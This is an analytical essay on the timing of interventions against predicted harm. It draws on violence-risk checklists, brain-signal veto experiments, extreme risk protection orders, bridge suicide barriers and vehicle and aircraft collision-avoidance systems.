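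The checklist's AUC was 0.61, lower than the 0.66 for the guide used to predict 5 to 12 years ahead. The checklist has done much better elsewhere. Hvidhjelm and Holst cite a pooled AUC of 0.826 in psychiatric settings, and *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment*, a review of research on adolescents in institutions, reports an AUC of 0.93. Behaviour on the day can evidently be far more informative than a man's history, but this depends heavily on who is being assessed. Hvidhjelm and Holst suggest that the six signs may look different in people with intellectual disabilities. They also excluded ratings made within 24 hours of an earlier positive score, so their results cannot show whether prediction improves as a resident becomes more agitated.

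### The last seconds

Brain activity can give some warning of a movement before the person makes it. In 2008 Soon and colleagues scanned people who were choosing freely between a left and a right button. According to *Free will debates*, activity in two brain regions was related to the choice seven to ten seconds before they were aware of making it. But the predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the task with a more powerful scanner and found that the predictive patterns became more stable as the decision approached.

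Also in 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded individual neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They could predict a decision to move a finger with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 0.7 seconds before the moment the patients reported making it. That is better than the 60 per cent Soon and colleagues achieved several seconds ahead, but the two experiments used different methods, and Soon and colleagues predicted which button a person would press rather than when the person would decide to move.

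Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested whether people could still cancel a movement after a computer had predicted it. The computer looked for the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage at the scalp that begins more than a second before a spontaneous movement. Ten people each had a foot pedal, which they could press whenever they liked once a light had been green for two seconds. They won a point for pressing while the light was green and lost one for pressing after it had turned red.

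In the first stage, the light turned red at random. The researchers then trained a program on each person's brain recordings, comparing the 1.2 seconds before a movement with the 1.2 seconds before a round began. In the second stage, the program checked the person's brain activity every hundredth of a second and turned the light red when it predicted a movement. In the third stage, the researchers told the participants that a computer was being used to predict their movements and asked them to be unpredictable. Sensors on the calf showed when the muscles became active.

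| Outcome of the round | Random red light | Red light on prediction | Red light on prediction, participants informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after the light turned red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move after the red light but stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Did not move after the red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

The program was clearly better than chance at catching people who were about to move, but they still beat it in nearly a third of rounds. Knowing about the program did not help them beat it, and their readiness potentials kept the same shape.

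Participants could cancel the movement entirely if the light turned red more than about 0.2 seconds before their calf muscles became active. If it turned red later, they began to move but could often stop before the foot pressed the pedal, which took another 0.3 seconds on average. The movement therefore had two points of no return, one for starting it and a later one for completing it. *Probing for Intentions* describes another method that puts the first at about 0.13 seconds before the action. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, add that the point probably varies between attempts, and that it may be impossible to tell during an attempt whether it has passed.

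In the second stage, nearly half of the red lights led to no movement at all. Some of these were false alarms, but in other cases people may have been about to move and then stopped. To tell the two apart, the researchers looked for a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms. A program trained to recognise it scored 59 per cent on these rounds, compared with about 50 per cent, or chance, on rounds with random red lights. At least some of the participants had therefore been preparing to move, but the researchers could not say which ones. Police who stop a man a week before a predicted attack face the same uncertainty, without a second signal to check.

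### From a pedal to planned violence

The participants had all agreed to press the pedal, so the program only had to predict when they would do it. With a potentially violent man, the main question is whether he will act at all. The program had also learned from many earlier presses by each person, recorded through a cap of 64 electrodes, and no one has comparable recordings of a man committing murder.

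Pressing a pedal has no serious consequences. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential seen before arbitrary choices is absent before more deliberate ones. If so, the signal may be missing before the choices that matter most. A planned killing also involves decisions made days or months earlier, which a signal that appears a second before a movement cannot reveal.

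There is some evidence that readiness potentials also occur before frightening acts with more at stake. *To jump or not to jump* recorded them before 192-metre bungee jumps and before one-metre jumps, and they began at similar times and reached similar strengths. This similarity suggests that the signal contains little information about what the act is. A man reaching for a knife might produce much the same signal whether he meant to stab someone or slice bread.

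The experiment is better evidence that people can sometimes cancel a movement in the last fraction of a second, even when their brains are already preparing it. But the participants had agreed to obey the red light, while a man who wants to kill someone may ignore any signal to stop. Blankertz and colleagues also warn against using these brain signals to trigger critical actions. In a driving simulator, the signals could have started emergency braking about 130 milliseconds sooner, shortening the stopping distance by more than 3.5 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. But automatic braking would have removed the driver's chance to reconsider and, for example, steer round the obstacle instead.

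### Better prediction and better timing

Researchers who study prediction mostly ask how well a measurement forecasts an outcome. They do not usually ask whether acting on the forecast at that moment would do more good than acting earlier. Dziak and Nahum-Shani (2025), in *Constructing Evidence-Based Tailoring Variables for Adaptive Interventions*, separate these questions for treatments that change according to how a patient is doing.

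One example is a ten-week programme for reducing cannabis use. Everyone starts with a mobile app, and people who use it too little also get help from a human coach. The organisers can decide after two weeks or after four who needs a coach. App use in week four will probably predict the final result better because it is closer to it in time. But some people may have lost interest by then, and a coach may no longer be able to help them.

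Plotting predictive accuracy against time can show when waiting longer adds little. Dziak and Nahum-Shani suggest looking for the earliest time when the prediction is good enough, rather than the time when it is best. But the plot doesn't measure how well the coaching works at each date. The most direct way to find out is to assign people to different decision dates at random and compare results for the whole groups, including those who never needed a coach. Nobody could ethically run the same trial with men who may be about to kill, so the best time to intervene against violence will probably remain much less certain than the best time to offer coaching.

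### A gradual rise or a jump?

Confidence that a man will commit a harmful act seems more likely to change when he does something new, such as making a threat or buying a weapon, than simply as time passes. The research on long-range prediction gives little support to a steady rise in confidence as the act approaches. Records can place him in a group with a higher base rate, but after that an interceptor may learn almost nothing new from them for months.

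Suppose that 10 of 100 men will attack, but none of them decides to until the day before. Until then, an interceptor that cannot tell them apart should give each man a 10 per cent chance of attacking. On the last day, six of the future attackers buy a weapon, and so do three of the other men. The estimate rises to 67 per cent for the men who bought weapons and falls to about 4 per cent for the rest. The decisions to attack changed the interceptor's estimates only when they left a visible trace, and four of the ten attackers left none.

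If each man decided on a different day, the average confidence about future attackers could rise smoothly even though the estimate for each man jumped. Something similar may happen in the brain. Schurger and colleagues have argued that the readiness potential looks gradual partly because researchers average many recordings of random fluctuations, and that the commitment to move comes only shortly before the movement. The Danish checklist suggests that risk can also build up gradually within a day, since it increased with each extra sign.

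An impulsive act may involve no plan that anyone could discover. At the Danish home, staff recorded no provocation for 35 per cent of the severe incidents. About 23 per cent involved refusing a resident something, 10 per cent asking a resident to do something, and 8 per cent bad news. Staff completed the checklist at the end of each eight-hour shift, so a resident could score zero and then become violent over something that happened later.

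Staff may know that they are about to refuse a request or deliver bad news, though, and they can prepare for a violent reaction even if they do not expect one from that resident. The checklist also worked better when staff and residents spent more time together. It gave a positive score before 42 per cent of incidents on the evening shift, compared with 14 per cent on the night shift. Close observation at risky moments can therefore give some warning of impulsive violence, but perhaps only minutes or seconds before the act. Restricting access to lethal means can reduce the harm without anyone predicting who will act.

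## Which options disappear with delay, and can measures be taken in stages?

The case for acting early also assumes that delay leaves fewer and harsher measures. This is broadly true for the man who may attack the partner who is leaving him. But some of the lightest measures work in the last few seconds if someone has already prepared them.

### The measures available against one man

These are the main ways of stopping him, with a rough judgement about each:

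| Measure | Lead time needed | Burden on him | Duration | Reversible? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or treatment | Weeks or months | Very small if voluntary | Months | Yes | Uncertain, and depends on his taking part |
| Warning him | Minutes to months | Small | One conversation | No, because he now knows that someone suspects him | Uncertain |
| Removing weapons | Hours or days | Moderate | Weeks to years | Mostly | Low for a knife, higher for a gun |
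| Watching him | Days | Small for a day, heavy over months | As long as it continues | It can stop, but he does not get his privacy back | Depends on how fast help can arrive |
| Shielding her | Minutes to weeks | Almost none | Until he is no longer a danger | Partly | High while he cannot reach her |
| Detention | Hours | Severe | A night to many years | Partly | High while it lasts |
| Force | Seconds | Severe, possibly fatal | Moments | Often not | Depends on who is there |

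Treatment is the first option lost to delay because it takes weeks to work. Taking away a person's knife would achieve little even a week before the predicted act, since they can buy another in any kitchen shop, whereas replacing a gun may mean passing a background check.

Delay can also make the same measure worse. Bondu and colleagues point out that people who decide late have to skip some steps or do several at once, as pilots do when they prepare for an emergency landing. If the woman has six months, she can find a flat that suits her and keep the address from him, but if she has only an hour, she has to leave with what she can carry.

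Shielding a potential victim places almost no burden on the potential attacker, but she bears the burden of moving house and hiding. The formula for the best time to intervene counts only the potential attacker's burden, so an interceptor that used it without correction would choose to move her too often.

Early measures can impose a heavy burden. Suppose being watched imposes one unit of burden a day. Six months of surveillance then imposes about 180 units, nine times the burden of detention in the 1,000-person example and nearly as much as the burden of force. The person being watched bears all of this even if he was never going to attack.

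A measure that takes effect late can restrict a person very little. A strong front door does nothing to an attacker until he tries to break it down, and it still works at the last moment. Police have stopped some plots in a similar way, by secretly making the plotters' weapons harmless. The occupant has to install the door before the attacker arrives, but she can do so without being at all sure that he will come, so she can prepare early without restricting him until he attacks.

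### Blocking an act at the last moment

Like the locked door, a barrier on a bridge acts at the last moment, doesn't require anyone to predict who will need it, and hardly affects anyone else. Yet the board that runs the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco repeatedly rejected proposals for one for decades. In the 1950s, one supervisor argued that people were going to kill themselves anyway.

In 1978 Richard Seiden, a professor at Berkeley, published a follow-up of 515 people whom others had stopped from killing themselves at the bridge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Golden Gate Bridge’s new suicide barrier works* (2026), about 90 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes, often decades later. People whom a passer-by or an officer can hold back may be less determined than those who jump, and some probably received help afterwards. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile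 with the supervisor's claim.

One explanation is that people often decide suddenly. The Los Angeles Times also cites a study of survivors aged 13 to 34, nearly half of whom had deliberated for less than 20 minutes and 24 per cent for less than five. If a barrier delays such a person by half an hour, the impulse may pass. However, the study could not include people who died, and they may have deliberated for longer.

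*Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* pooled ten studies of bridges and found 84 per cent fewer suicides at the site after a barrier was installed. For cliffs, the estimated reduction was 28 per cent, but the estimate was so uncertain that there may have been no reduction.

Workers finished installing steel nets below the Golden Gate Bridge's walkways in January 2024. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* that suicides fell by 73 per cent, from 2.48 a month before the work began to 0.67 a month in the year after it ended. Branch reported in *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore* that eight people died in 2024 and four in 2025, compared with about 30 a year for decades. All four deaths in 2025 came in the first half of the year. But one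 person died early in 2026, and that November surfers helped to rescue a man who had gone over the railing, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Surfers Help Rescue Person From Water After Jump From Golden Gate Bridge*.

The nets do not close the bridge off completely, so part of their effect may be psychological. Shin and colleagues suggest that the prospect or experience of a painful landing deters people from going further. Fewer people may also be coming to the bridge, though the evidence for this is weak. Staff and others stopped 94 people in 2025, compared with about 173 a year while the nets were being installed, but the average between 2000 and mid-2018 was only about 99 a year. The extra interventions during installation may also explain some of the 26 per cent fall in deaths over that period.

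### Abandoned, postponed or moved?

A person who meets a barrier may give up, try again later, or go somewhere else. Shin and colleagues had data only from the bridge, so they could not check for deaths elsewhere. In the pooled studies, suicides at nearby sites did not change on average, although the estimate is compatible with a rise of up to 20 per cent. The effect may vary over time. In Toronto, deaths at a comparable bridge rose while workers were building a barrier on the Bloor Street Viaduct and for two years afterwards, then fell back.

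*Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues, 2023) examined suicides by jumping across the Australian state of Victoria. The West Gate Bridge in Melbourne had accounted for 41 per cent of them. None occurred there in the nearly 12 years after workers completed a barrier, and the number across the state was 65 per cent lower than expected.

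The actual number of suicides at places other than bridges rose from 93 in the nine years before the work to 143 in the nearly nine years after it. In the statistical model, population growth and an existing trend account for this rise, so the finding that people did not move to other places depends on the model having estimated that trend correctly.

Total suicides in Victoria showed no clear change after the West Gate Bridge barrier was built. A psychiatrist writing for MDedge uses results like this to question the value of barriers, but acknowledges that too few suicides are by jumping to change a region's total much. The bridge had accounted for about 2 per cent of Victoria's suicides. The estimated change in the total ranged from 7 per cent fewer to 11 per cent more, which is too wide a range to detect the barrier's effect even if everyone who would have died at the bridge had lived.

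Authorities in Auckland removed a safety barrier from Grafton Bridge and later put one back. Suicides from the bridge rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a year after the removal and stopped after the replacement, according to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*. Suicides by jumping across the city did not change. Some people may have gone elsewhere, or the numbers may have been too small to show a difference.

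Blocking an act in one place can save lives even if the person attempts it elsewhere. Whitmer and Woods (2013), in *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier*, put the chance of dying at 98 per cent for a jump from the Golden Gate Bridge and 47 per cent for an attempt elsewhere. On those figures, if 100 people were blocked at the bridge and all tried again elsewhere, 51 fewer would die.

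This evidence applies only partly to violence. A suicidal crisis may pass within the hour, and some people are drawn to one particular bridge, but a man who wants to kill his former partner is fixed on her and can try again next week. American states impose waiting periods on gun buyers partly to let despair and anger subside. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that these may reduce gun suicides, but that evidence of fewer gun homicides is limited.

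A locked door may be enough to end an attack that began in a sudden rage, but it may only postpone one that the attacker has planned for months. In Monckton-Smith's study, a man whose victim talked him out of strangling her later killed his next partner. Blocking a planned attack does lasting good only if something else changes before the attacker can try again, for example if he is arrested or the victim moves to an address he cannot find.

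### Starting with what can be reversed

A response can be staged, as when aircraft systems alert pilots to nearby traffic before telling them to climb or descend. Bondu and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that brakes as soon as it detects a possible obstacle on the motorway. If it turns out to be a dark spot on the road, the car releases the brake.

Reversing a decision wastes any work already done that is of no use under the new decision. An interceptor should therefore hold off on a measure it will probably have to reverse, and act sooner on one that is likely to stand. It also has to respond to new evidence without changing its decision every time some arrives. Bondu and colleagues knew of only one method that accounted for the waste from such changes, so the theory is of little help to a police officer deciding whether to lift a restriction.

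A first step can also produce evidence. Suppose that 5 of 100 men will attack a former partner, and a court orders all 100 to stay away from their former partners. If four of those five break the order, and so do 19 of the other 95, the estimated chance that a man will attack rises from 5 to 17 per cent for those who break it and falls to about 1 per cent for those who obey. Detaining all 100 would keep them away more reliably, but would reveal much less about which of them were dangerous. This test is safe only if someone notices a breach quickly and can respond.

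California removes guns in stages from people who seem dangerous. A judge can bar someone from having guns for 21 days, and at a later hearing a judge decides whether to extend the ban, currently for up to five years. Pear, Schleimer and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order*, studied 679 people who received such orders between 2016 and 2019. Most had threatened other people, and more than a quarter of the cases involving threats or violence against others concerned an intimate partner. Of the 498 cases with a recorded hearing, about one in five ended there without an extension.

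Arrests for violence were 71 per cent lower during the orders than in the six months before them, and 75 per cent lower in the six months after they expired. The orders probably caused only part of this fall, because judges issue them at a moment of crisis and many people would have calmed down anyway. In some cases the authorities also arrested the person or started mental health proceedings. The fall was similar whether or not the court file recorded that any guns were removed, although everyone under an order was banned from buying more. In Washington and Indiana, a larger share of people were arrested after an order than before it.

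Nobody in the California study legally bought a gun while an order was in force, but one person bought several between two orders, which shows the danger of lifting a measure too soon.

### All three measures in sequence

In the 1,000-person example, the interceptor could use only one measure, and the best was detention a day ahead, worth 38,700 units. In a staged version, it can offer support to everyone a month ahead, detain some of them a day ahead, and use force at the last minute against anyone who is still about to act. The detection rates at each moment are the same as before, and each measure works just as well on people whom the earlier ones failed to stop.

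| Stage | Future offenders remaining | People affected | Acts prevented | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 50 | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Detention | 20 | 64 | 16.2 | 1,288 |
| Force | 3.8 | 5 | 2.7 | 970 |

Support persuades 30 of the 50 future offenders to give up, which leaves 20. The day-ahead evidence identifies 90 per cent of them, or 18, and wrongly flags about 46 of the other 980 people. Detention stops 16.2 of the 18 on average. At the last minute, the interceptor uses force on the remaining 3.8 future offenders and on one harmless person.

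Together the three measures prevent about 49 of the 50 acts. They avoid 48,860 units of harm at a total burden of 3,258, so the net value is about 45,600. With detention alone, nine or ten of the acts would still happen. The sequence also reduces the number of people detained from 90 to 64, because most of the future offenders give up before the detention stage.

Detention is still the most important of the three. Removing it would reduce the sequence's value to about 38,800, compared with 43,200 for removing support and 43,900 for removing force.

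The assumption that the measures work independently is optimistic, because the men who turn down support may be the most determined and also harder to stop later. In the worst case, support would persuade only men whom detention would have stopped anyway, and force would fail against everyone whom detention had not stopped. The sequence would then prevent no more acts than detention alone, and its value would fall to about 36,200. Staging works best when the measures reach different people, for example when support helps men in despair and detention stops men who want revenge.

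### How light measures spread

Because light measures seem to have so few drawbacks, the authorities may use them on far more people, which criminologists call net-widening. The formula makes this more likely. In the example, it justifies offering support wherever more than 1 person in 600 would commit the act, which could mean contacting nearly 600 harmless people for each future offender.

Better detection can have the same effect. *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge* describes a South Korean bridge where a video detection system multiplied interventions by 2.4 without a significant change in deaths. Deaths there were rare, so a real reduction may have been too small to detect. The cameras may also have led staff to intervene with many people who would not have jumped.

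California plans to install both a fence and AI cameras on the Coronado Bay Bridge in San Diego. *California's Solution to Its Deadliest Bridge* (Torres Rodríguez, 2026) reports that the cameras will look for "unusual activity". A fence restricts only people who try to get past it, but such cameras may flag someone whose car has broken down.

Defenders of staging can reply that light measures replace heavier ones, as in the example, where support reduces the number of detentions. This holds only if the authorities do not lower their standard for detention once they know more people's names. It also depends on the first step being light. If support imposed a burden of more than about 3.4 units per person instead of 1, the interceptor would do better to skip it and begin with detention. Because 1,000 people bear this burden, a small error in estimating it per person has a large effect on the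 total.

For *Perceived consequences of extreme risk protection orders*, Pear, Knoepke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people who had been under California's gun orders. Fourteen thought that the order had prevented no violence because they had never been a serious threat. They had an obvious reason to say so, and nobody can now check whether they were right. Some also described losing jobs or homes because the order appeared in background checks. One woman said that landlords had turned her down even though a judge had thrown her case out, so the order was still harming her after the state had dropped it.

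California does not automatically seal the records of these orders. Sealing them when an order lapses would make the first stage much easier to reverse. Measures that identify nobody, such as a barrier or a lock, create no such records.

### When an early contact backfires

An early approach may also warn a man who is planning an attack, and he might then hide his preparations, bring the attack forward or become more determined. In the California interviews, one man who had received an order after threatening to kill his ex-wife's boyfriend or the boyfriend's children said it had at first made him feel that everyone was against him and that he no longer cared what happened. He later decided he had to turn his life around, and came to think the order had helped. Another man said his order had led him to consider suicide.

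Hardening may be rare, and support may still prevent more acts than it provokes. Suppose, in the example, that the 20 men whom support fails to persuade learn to hide their plans, so that the day-ahead evidence identifies fewer than the original 90 per cent of them. Support is still worth offering as long as that evidence identifies more than about 63 per cent. This assumes that the last-minute evidence still identifies all of them, which is optimistic if they have learned to hide their plans.

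Offering help at the first contact may matter too. None of the 24 people said the gun order itself came with an offer of mental health care or other services, though some found help through a psychiatric hold or a criminal court. A man who loses his guns and gets no help still has the reason for his anger, and he has now been warned and perhaps humiliated.

The woman can take some first steps that reveal little to him, such as changing her locks or asking a neighbour to call the police if he appears. But helping her to leave is risky, because a separation can trigger an attack within hours, too soon to work through the stages one at a time. The later steps therefore need to be ready before she goes, with a safe address arranged and the police already aware of the danger.

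## How do collision-avoidance systems choose when to step in?

Engineers who design emergency brakes for cars and collision warnings for aircraft have to decide in advance, in seconds and metres, when the system will step in. They face the same choice between acting early and acting late as someone watching a dangerous man, but they can calculate much more of it.

### Braking for the driver

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and applies the brakes if a crash seems imminent. *Time to collision* is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a stationary car 56 metres ahead is two seconds away.

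Braking can prevent a crash only while the gap is at least as long as the car's stopping distance. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop, so it must brake at least v ÷ 2a seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle. If the car has to move a distance w sideways to avoid the obstacle and can accelerate sideways at b, swerving takes √(2w ÷ b) seconds at any speed, so it must start at least that long before impact.

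Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and to swerve clear it has to move two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared, which takes about 0.9 seconds. At 30 km/h, braking can still prevent the collision 0.5 seconds beforehand, when it is already too late to swerve. At 100 km/h, braking has to begin 1.7 seconds beforehand, but the driver could wait another 0.8 seconds and still swerve clear.

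Designers generally prefer to wait until the driver can hardly avoid the crash alone. Most drivers who close quickly on another car are about to brake, turn or overtake, and the sensors cannot detect which. Hansman's *Information & Signal Detection Theory* describes the trade-off in timing a warning. A driver who is warned too early would have avoided the hazard anyway and learns to distrust the system, while a warning that comes too late doesn't prevent the crash.

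At low speeds, a system can wait until the driver no longer has room to swerve and still stop the car in time. At 100 km/h, a system that waited that long would start braking 25 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 70 km/h, with about half the energy it would have had without braking. To prevent the crash, the system has to brake while the driver could still steer clear.

A warning has to come even earlier because the driver needs time to react. The most common reaction time in Hansman's example is about 1.1 seconds. At 100 km/h, a driver with that reaction time would need the warning at least 2.8 seconds before the collision, and drivers who react more slowly would need it earlier.

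### The American rule

In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, these vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (about 100 km/h). They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at 62 mph, the system has to brake while the driver could still swerve.

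NHTSA forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has studied real crashes and found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as the same models without them.

The rule's deadline for major carmakers is September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031. The extension is still only a proposal, although some trade publications reported it as settled, including FenderBender in *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. NHTSA cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency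 Braking Deadline* (2026). High speeds are difficult for these systems partly because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. On the figures above, a car needs 48 metres to stop from 62 mph and about 100 metres from 90 mph, so its sensors must recognise the obstacle from about twice as far away.

Carmakers have fought the rule in court, and their trade association said it would "endlessly" frustrate drivers. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained of brakes triggered by the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend. NHTSA has been investigating some Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. In some cases the truck stopped completely in a traffic lane, where the vehicle behind could hit it.

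### When people stop trusting the alarm

Engineers use the term *nuisance alert* for an alert the user did not need. If there are too many, people respond late or turn the system off. At Los Angeles International Airport, controllers once silenced the audible alert on their radar system because of a false alarm. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet.

False alarms also distract people from other work. Colcombe found that pilots using automated aids with higher false alarm rates did worse at tracking and memory tasks.

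One possible remedy is to warn in stages, with a mild caution before the urgent alarm. In a driving experiment, people who received early, multi-stage warnings that also showed the direction of the hazard avoided it more often than people who received no early warning. They also reported high trust. But Colcombe found that lowering the alert threshold still hurt pilots' performance on their other tasks when the alerts had an added stage. Staging may help people respond to real hazards, but it may not make needless interruptions less disruptive.

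Trust depends on what people believe about an alert, and those beliefs may be wrong. In *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, Winder and Kuchar (2000) point out that a pilot may dismiss a necessary alert as a false alarm.

### Warning pilots in two stages

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to estimate their distance, direction and altitude. It alerts pilots in two stages (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). First, a *traffic advisory* announces "Traffic, Traffic" and highlights the other aircraft on a display, so that the pilots can look for it and prepare to manoeuvre. If a manoeuvre becomes necessary, a *resolution advisory* instructs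 them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. TCAS may later strengthen, weaken or reverse this instruction.

TCAS projects the paths of the two aircraft in straight lines and estimates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. It issues an alert if both figures are small. It then compares a climb with a descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more room and the gentlest rate that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

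Aircraft often depart from a straight line. One climbing towards another may be about to level off safely below it, but TCAS cannot detect this in advance. Most resolution advisories in the United States occur during normal, safe flying, and about half involve aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart in altitude. In some situations, more than 80 per cent of alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

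TCAS also relied on pilots to follow its instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, it instructed one aircraft to climb and another to descend. The pilot who should have climbed followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that one pilot was not complying and instructing the other to climb. Engineers later modified it to handle that situation.

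### Calculating the alert backwards

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the intended successor to TCAS, replaces most of these hand-written rules with a calculation. Its designers model the probability of each aircraft's next movement, including the chance that a pilot responds slowly. They set a large penalty for a near collision, a small one for an alert, and further penalties for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

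A computer then solves the model by *dynamic programming*, the backward method used in the general stopping model. For each possible position, it calculates the average penalty for telling the pilot to climb, telling the pilot to descend, and staying silent, and records the choice with the lowest penalty in a table. The full model may have 10 million states, but the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, ACAS X updates its estimate of the aircraft's positions every second and looks up the best action in the table.

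If two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to delay the alert until it is clearer which will end up higher. An immediate alert might be unnecessary or might send the pilot in the wrong direction. In a simplified version of the ACAS X model, where pilots always take five seconds to respond, the system gives no alert in the last five seconds before a possible collision because an alert can no longer help.

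Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in simulations, using recorded radar data and models of air traffic. The risk of collision was 47 per cent lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, and ACAS X issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. Of every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without either system, about 90 would still happen with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X. But ACAS X issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, a situation its designers had not explicitly modelled. These are simulated results from a laboratory that helped develop both systems, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison in service would be.

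### What should trigger an alert?

Engineers have tried several triggers for collision alerts on parallel runway approaches, because an aircraft that strays from its approach can hit its neighbour within seconds. Winder and Kuchar compare three systems, including the Precision Runway Monitor and a NASA system. The Precision Runway Monitor alerts controllers when an aircraft enters a forbidden strip between the two approach paths, whether or not it threatens another aircraft. The NASA system predicts the paths of both aircraft and issues an alert if the two may come too close within a set time.

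A system developed at MIT calculates whether the endangered aircraft could still escape, and delays the alert as long as the chance of a collision during the escape manoeuvre is below 1 in 1,000. This limit matches the accident rate estimated for the Precision Runway Monitor, as Carpenter and Kuchar explain in *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*.

The MIT system is the closest of the three to pure last-moment interception. It preserves a safe way out, but it doesn't check whether a collision would happen without the alert. It may therefore order an escape because escaping is becoming harder, even if the other aircraft would have missed. Winder and Kuchar conclude that a practical system will probably have to combine elements of all three.

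### The system operating characteristic curve

Kuchar also developed a way to compare alerting systems, the *system operating characteristic curve*. *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) explains how to draw it. The horizontal axis shows the probability that an alert is unnecessary, and the vertical axis shows the probability that no collision follows an alert. Each setting of the threshold gives one point on the curve.

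An early threshold usually gives a point towards the upper right, with few collisions but many needless alerts. A late one gives a point lower and further left. The ideal is the top left corner, where every alert is necessary and prevents a collision. On the diagonal, a collision is as likely with an alert as without one, so the system has no benefit, and below the diagonal, alerts make a collision more likely.

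Better sensors and faster brakes move the point in different directions. In this invented example, 100 crashes would happen without the system, which responds to every threatened crash and never causes one:

| System | Time of action before collision | Needless activations | Crashes that still happen | Share of activations that are needless | Share of activations with no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
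| Original | 2 seconds | 100 | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| Better sensors | 2 seconds | 25 | 20 | 20% | 84% |
| Faster brakes | 2 seconds | 100 | 4 | 50% | 98% |
| Faster brakes, used later | 1 second | 25 | 10 | 20% | 92% |

Better sensors remove three-quarters of the needless activations, which moves the point to the left. The point also drops from 90 to 84 per cent, although there are no more crashes than before. Needless activations almost always end safely, so removing them lowers the percentage of activations that end safely. Winder and Kuchar warn against using the vertical axis alone as a measure of safety.

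Faster brakes move the point straight up if the timing stays the same. They also let the designer make the system wait another second, when the sensors can judge the danger better. In the last row, needless activations fall to a quarter of the original number and crashes fall to half, with the same sensors.

In Winder and Kuchar's simulations of parallel approaches, the benefit of an alert depended heavily on how the pilot responded. They compared turning away while climbing with climbing alone. In an ideal case, where the alert came the instant the other aircraft strayed, both manoeuvres prevented the collision, and the aircraft passed about 700 feet apart with the climb alone and nearly 2,500 feet apart with the climbing turn. With realistic errors, the climb alone led to about 40 times as many collisions as the climbing turn and was hardly better than having no alerts.

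Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, found that warnings of rear-end crashes between cars were limited mainly by uncertainty about how quickly drivers would respond. The expected sensor errors made little difference. Automatic braking removes the uncertainty about drivers because it does not wait for them to respond, though the tests NHTSA cited suggest that sensing is still a problem at high speeds and in the dark.

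### Where the comparison with violence fails

Engineers can replay a recorded encounter with a different threshold and see whether the aircraft would have collided. They also know roughly how fast a car can stop, so they can estimate when it must brake. There is no similar way to calculate the last moment at which someone can be talked out of an attack, or to replay events without the intervention and see whether he would have gone through with it.

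Drivers and pilots do learn how collision-avoidance systems behave, but nearly all of them want to avoid a crash, so they have little reason to resent being stopped, hide their approach or try again later. Airlines and regulators have discouraged pilots from climbing or descending fast just before they level off, because this sets off needless TCAS alerts. Slowing the climb or descent first makes both the pilots' work and the system's predictions easier. A man planning an attack wants the harm to happen, and if he knows when the interceptor will act, he can plan around it.

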